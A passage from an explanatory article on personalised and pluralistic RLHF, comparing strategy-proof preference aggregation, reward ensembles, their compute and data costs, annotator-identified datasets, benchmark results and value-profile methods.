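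Payments are another solution. Suppose three people from the larger group and two from the smaller one report their values, and the system picks the response with the highest total. If everyone reports truthfully, it picks B. If a member of the larger group lies enough to make A win, that person gains 0.5, but the other four lose 1 in total. Charging the liar for that loss makes the lie unprofitable. But two or more people who coordinate their lies may still gain.

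Chanwoo Park and co-workers applied mechanism design of this kind to RLHF in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024). Annotators report probabilities instead of simple choices, and the mechanism maximises a measure of social welfare while making truthful reporting their best strategy. Such a scheme has to measure how much the outcome matters to annotators in the same units as the payments, which is harder for a moral view than for a bid in an auction.

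Later work avoids payments. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, proposes an algorithm based on medians of the annotators' estimated rewards. A median is hard to manipulate. If five people want answers of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 900 words, the median is 200. If the last person asks for 9,000 words instead, the median stays at 200, while the mean rises from 320 to 1,940.

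The median ignores how strongly the person at the end of the range feels, so this protection can lead to a worse policy. Buening and co-workers prove that, with k annotators, any fully strategy-proof algorithm can do k times worse than the best policy. Their own algorithm is only approximately strategy-proof, but it approaches the best policy as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow, if the data cover the relevant responses well enough.

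## What the methods cost and how they compare

Ordinary RLHF learns one reward model and one policy from anonymous comparisons. The table shows what each of the seven alternatives needs instead. "Each use" means answering a prompt after training.

| Approach | Labels | What it stores | Extra training | Extra work for each use | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Anonymous comparisons | k rewards, one policy | k rewards, which all score every response in policy training | None | Lasting disagreement between people |
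| MaxMin-RLHF | Comparisons with annotator identifiers | A reward for each group, one policy | Several rounds of sorting annotators and refitting rewards | None | Differences within a group |
| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | Vote shares, ideally from several people per pair | k rewards, k policies | k rewards in sequence, then k policies | Choosing a policy or running several | How strongly people feel, and who holds which view |
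| Distributional preference learning (DPL) | Anonymous comparisons | One reward model that outputs a distribution, one policy | Almost none | None | How one person's scores for different responses are related |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | Several comparisons from each person | One reward, an encoder, one policy that takes the user's vector | The encoder, and policy training over many vectors | A few answers from each new user | Tastes unlike any annotator's |
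| Reward bases | Comparisons with annotator identifiers | K shared rewards, K weights per user | Weights for every annotator | Answers from each new user, then a personal policy or a choice among sampled responses | Tastes that no weighted sum of the bases matches |
| Multi-objective rewards | Ratings or comparisons for each quality | A score for each quality, one or more policies | Labels and a score for each quality | Setting weights, and sometimes running several policies | Qualities that nobody named |

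### Memory and computing time

Eight separate reward models with 8 billion parameters each, stored at two bytes per parameter, take 128 GB. The alternative that uses the least memory is one shared network with eight linear heads. If the network turns each response into 4,096 numbers, the heads have 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 parameters and add 66 KB to the network's 16 GB.

Low-rank adapters take more storage than linear heads but less than separate full models. With a rank of 16 on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-8B, each adapter has about 42 million parameters, so eight add 0.67 GB. Adapters don't save computing time over separate models, because each one changes the network's internal values. Scoring a response eight ways therefore takes eight passes through the network, while linear heads need only one.

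Linear heads save resources, but they all compute their scores from the same 4,096 numbers. If the network produces the same numbers for two responses, no head can score them differently. A network trained on pooled labels may also lose the features on which people disagree, since opposite preferences partly cancel out. This may be why Barreto and colleagues predicted new users' choices less accurately with features from a pooled reward model.

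Training a policy for each reward can cost more than learning the rewards. Running a network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. A reward model learns from responses that already exist, so six is the whole cost. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, has to do more:

- The policy writes new responses (2 operations).
- The reward model scores them (2).
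- The starting policy computes their probabilities for the KL penalty (2).
- The algorithm updates the policy and a second network that predicts future reward (12).

If all four networks are the same size, PPO takes about 18 operations per parameter for each token, and it often goes over the same responses several times. It also needs more memory than training a reward model. A common set-up uses 16 bytes per trained parameter, because it stores gradients and running averages as well as the weights. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model then takes 128 GB, while PPO with four networks of that size takes 288 GB.

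Eight fully fine-tuned policies take 128 GB to store, even if their rewards were linear heads that took up only 66 kilobytes. Halpern and colleagues argue for keeping a pairwise-calibrated ensemble small, partly because every policy must be stored and queried. They also think a few shared viewpoints carry less risk of echo chambers than a model tailored to each person.

VPL avoids this multiplication by training one policy that takes the user's vector as input. Kalra and colleagues report that P3L takes much less compute to train than VPL, but P3L then runs reinforcement learning again for each new user. A developer can skip policy training and use a personal reward to pick the best of n responses from one policy, but generating each answer then takes n times as much compute.

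### Dividing the labels

Separate rewards also need more data. As a rule of thumb in statistics, fitting P parameters to N comparisons raises the average loss on new comparisons by about P/(2N) above the lowest loss the model could reach, provided N is much larger than P.

Suppose a developer has 200,000 comparisons and fits linear heads with 4,096 parameters each. One pooled head has an excess loss of 0.010. With a separate head for each group, the average excess loss is 0.020 for two groups and 0.082 for eight.

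Separate heads are worthwhile if fitting each group better lowers the loss by more than the extra heads add to it. In the three-response example with noisy choices, knowing a person's group lowers the loss on the comparison of A with B by 0.06. That easily justifies two heads, which add 0.01. If eight groups differed by the same amount, separate heads would add 0.07 and make predictions slightly worse.

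Small groups do worse than the average. A group that supplied 10,000 comparisons, 5% of the total, has an excess loss of at least 0.20.

Sharing parameters across groups reduces the number the model needs. If the eight groups' rewards are weighted sums of two shared bases, the model has 2 × 4,096 + 8 × 2 = 8,208 parameters, and the average excess loss falls from 0.082 to 0.021. But if one group cares about something that neither basis measures, more data won't correct its reward.

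### Datasets that identify their annotators

Many of these methods depend on datasets that link each judgement to the person who made it. PRISM, the one researchers use most often for chatbots, recorded five or six conversations per participant. Participants rated several models' responses from 1 to 100.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) used selected parts of PRISM and of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models. Few Chatbot Arena users supplied enough data for personalisation, because its public data has 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about 2.5 each. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) also used datasets from opinion surveys and content moderation, where people answered many more questions.

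Community Alignment is much larger. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected it for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and balanced each country's sample by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, so the dataset has repeated votes as well as identified annotators. Annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing.

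| Dataset | What people judged | People | Judgements | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Chatbot responses | 3,603 | 233,319 | About 65 |
| PRISM, selected users | Chatbot responses | 723 | 16,705 | 22 (median) |
| Chatbot Arena, selected users | Chatbot responses | 131 | 1,338 | 7 (median) |
| OpinionQA, one survey | US opinion questions | About 10,000 | 731,000 | About 73 |
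| DICES | Toxicity of conversations | 160 | 65,000 | About 400 |

Identifiers don't help much if everyone has to choose between similar responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this by surveying 15,000 people in the same five countries. For each prompt, participants chose among four responses, including two that expressed opposite values: secular versus traditional, or self-expression versus economic and physical security.

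People in every country varied widely in the values they preferred, but the 21 language models tested on the same prompts gave English answers that were almost all secular and favoured self-expression. These answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four separate responses to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. This share rose to 60% when the researchers asked for four responses with diverse values at once.

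The Community Alignment paper then tests four methods, including supervised training and DPO, for steering models towards each of the four values. All four worked poorly with ordinary responses, even PRISM's, which came from 21 different models. They worked much better with responses deliberately written to differ, so the Community Alignment dataset uses responses of this kind. Such responses also provoke more disagreement than ordinary ones, which makes the dataset better suited to learning what people disagree about than to estimating how often they disagree.

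### Tests with simulated and real annotators

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets, mostly using Llama-2-7B. The methods included a single reward model, a separate reward model for each user, VPL, and personalised reward modelling (PRM). PRM learns a vector for each user and trains one reward model on two losses, one using that user's vector and the other using a generic vector shared by all users.

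The table shows how much the users disagreed. A pair counts as strongly contested if at least 30% of users disagreed with the majority. The last column gives the lowest and highest rates at which individual users' choices matched the majority's.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Strongly contested pairs | Match with majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
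| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 real | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

Personalisation helped most on P-SOUPS, whose simulated users have opposite preferences by design. Methods differed in accuracy by up to 36% when users disagreed strongly. PRM was the most accurate on all three datasets, and separate reward models came second, up to 6% behind. This result fits the argument for sharing parameters, although the separate models did well partly because each simulated user supplied far more comparisons than a real person would.

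On the Reddit data, nearly all the methods, including the single reward model, performed about equally well, so personalisation brought little benefit but did no clear harm. The Reddit data had more strongly contested pairs than PersonalLLM, so contested pairs alone don't make personalisation useful. The same people also have to dissent consistently. One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and the single reward model failed to capture that user's preferences. A separate model captured them, and PRM captured them only partly.

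Group preference optimisation (GPO) trains a small network to predict a person's choices from a few examples. With 30 to 300 comparisons from each new PersonalLLM user, it came close to a reward model trained on about 100,000 comparisons from that user. But it had failed to learn the opposing preferences in P-SOUPS. For new users, using the reward model of the most similar existing user worked only slightly better than the single reward.

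Dong and colleagues also measured what they call the personalisation tax. They took a reward model that was already accurate on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on individual users' choices and tested it on RewardBench. Accuracy on both fell by up to 20% with the two simulated datasets but stayed about the same with the Reddit data. The fall may come partly from fine-tuning on narrow, artificial data. Fine-tuning the same model on everyone's pooled choices would show how much of the fall is due to personalisation.

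A single reward did better in the largest test with real users. Ryan and colleagues kept only users with at least five comparisons, prompts that seemed suitable for personalisation, and pairs on which five language models disagreed about the better response. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 2,830 pairs of responses written by Gemini 3 Flash. In each pair, one response meets the personal criteria that the source dataset lists for that user's question, and the other was written to avoid them.

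The table shows the percentage of pairs in which reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B identified the preferred response. The figures for Personalized RewardBench are averages over its three subject areas, weighted by the number of pairs in each. SynthesizeMe adds a written description of the user and examples of their choices.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | Personalized RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
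| Single reward | 68.3 | 64.3 | 59.3 |
| VPL | 54.9 | 58.2 | 64.7 |
| GPO | 56.7 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| PAL | 56.7 | 54.2 | 50.0 |
| SynthesizeMe with fine-tuning | 69.7 | 62.7 | 60.3 |

On the real users' data, the single reward beat VPL, GPO and PAL by 6 to 13 points. It had the advantage of learning from the complete datasets, while the three personalised methods learned from the selected users' data. The result shows that a large pool of ordinary comparisons can be more useful than a few from the person whose preferences are being predicted, but not that personal information is useless. Adding SynthesizeMe's descriptions and examples to the single reward made no reliable difference.

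VPL and GPO did better than the single reward on Personalized RewardBench, where the responses in each pair differ mainly in how well they meet the user's personal criteria. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods that expect several comparisons from each person. Skywork's ordinary reward model of the same size averaged 68.8% without any information about the users, partly because the responses also differed in general quality. Human judges rated the preferred responses about 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, and the others 4.3 to 4.7.

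A reward model's accuracy on either benchmark only weakly predicts how good the resulting policy will be. Ma and colleagues ranked reward models by benchmark accuracy and by how well the resulting responses met users' criteria. For Personalized RewardBench, the rankings had a correlation of 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 responses and 0.37 after reinforcement learning. For Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, the correlation was at most 0.14. The policy had only 0.5 billion parameters, so the correlations could differ for larger models.

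### The case for one model

In many tasks, a personalised model can improve only a little on a single reward. Dong and colleagues think people would repeat at most about 90% of their own choices. If the figure is 90%, no model can predict more than 90% of those choices. On the Reddit data, the majority's choice already matches each annotator's 81% to 87% of the time, so a personalised model could gain at most 3 to 9 points over one that always predicted the majority's choice.

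Many conversations also involve no conflict of values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, looked for such conflicts in 10,000 opening requests to a chatbot. Even among requests for personal advice, only 25% involved a tension between values. Differences in style or background knowledge could still matter in the requests without one.

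Where people differ, a developer can give a single judge a written description of the user. Each user then adds a few hundred words of storage and no new parameters. Users can read and correct the description, which they can't do with VPL's vector, and the developer can reuse it with a newer model.

Sorensen and colleagues tested how much such descriptions, which they call value profiles, reveal about a person. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write a profile of a person's values from some of that person's ratings, then trained Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) to predict the person's other ratings from the profile. They measured how much the profiles lowered Gemma's loss on people who weren't in the training data.

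On the four largest of the six datasets, profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings. Giving the second model the ratings themselves worked better. Demographic details such as age and gender helped little, except in a US opinion survey where political affiliation predicted many answers. One of the four datasets had no human raters and instead treated each written value or right as a separate "person". The results for PRISM were too noisy for a firm conclusion.

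A few shared profiles sometimes did almost as well as personal ones. On DICES and the US opinion survey, assigning everyone to one of two profiles kept 60% and 51% of the useful information, respectively, and eight profiles roughly matched individual ones. Grouping worked less well on the other two large datasets. A developer could test shared profiles before training a separate reward model for each group.

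### Where written descriptions fail

SynthesizeMe produces its descriptions from comparisons by having a language model generate possible reasons for a user's choices and keeping those that correctly predict the user's choices. The language model then writes a persona from these reasons, and SynthesizeMe adds the most useful examples of past choices. Prompting Llama-3.1-8B with the result, without fine-tuning, raised accuracy from 53.7% to 61.6% on Chatbot Arena and from 52.8% to 55.2% on PRISM. These baselines are low partly because the benchmark contains only pairs on which language models disagreed.

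On Chatbot Arena, a 70-billion-parameter judge gained about 0.8 points for each additional comparison from the user, up to the 15 that Ryan and colleagues tested. The prompts didn't always help stronger judges. They lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 68.1% to 66.4% but raised it on PRISM from 56.5% to 57.8%.

The personas may be too general to distinguish people well. PRISM's participants had written a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. GPT-4o mini rated the best personas a strong match for their own user's statement 56% of the time, and for a randomly chosen user's statement about 47% of the time.

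In Ma and colleagues' tests, adding a user's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Someone's past questions about gardening, for example, may not help a model predict the tone they want in a condolence letter. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model turned the past questions into criteria for the current prompt.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that selecting values is also necessary when the model writes the response instead of judging it. They used a 57-item questionnaire to measure how important 19 values were to 959 people in the US, then used 152 varied profiles and 1,501 invented dilemmas. For each dilemma, a language model gave every value v a relevance r_v of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplied this by u_v, the value's importance to the user compared with that user's average, and put the two values with the highest products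 in the prompt.

Responses matched users' profiles better with these two values than with the full profile or demographic details. The gains were uneven, and values related to self-interest, such as power and achievement, were the hardest to express in responses. A close match doesn't prove that a user would prefer the response, since the researchers didn't try to predict people's choices. The best results came from combining the prompt with 19 separately trained adapters, one for each value, so the most successful version again had many components to train and store.
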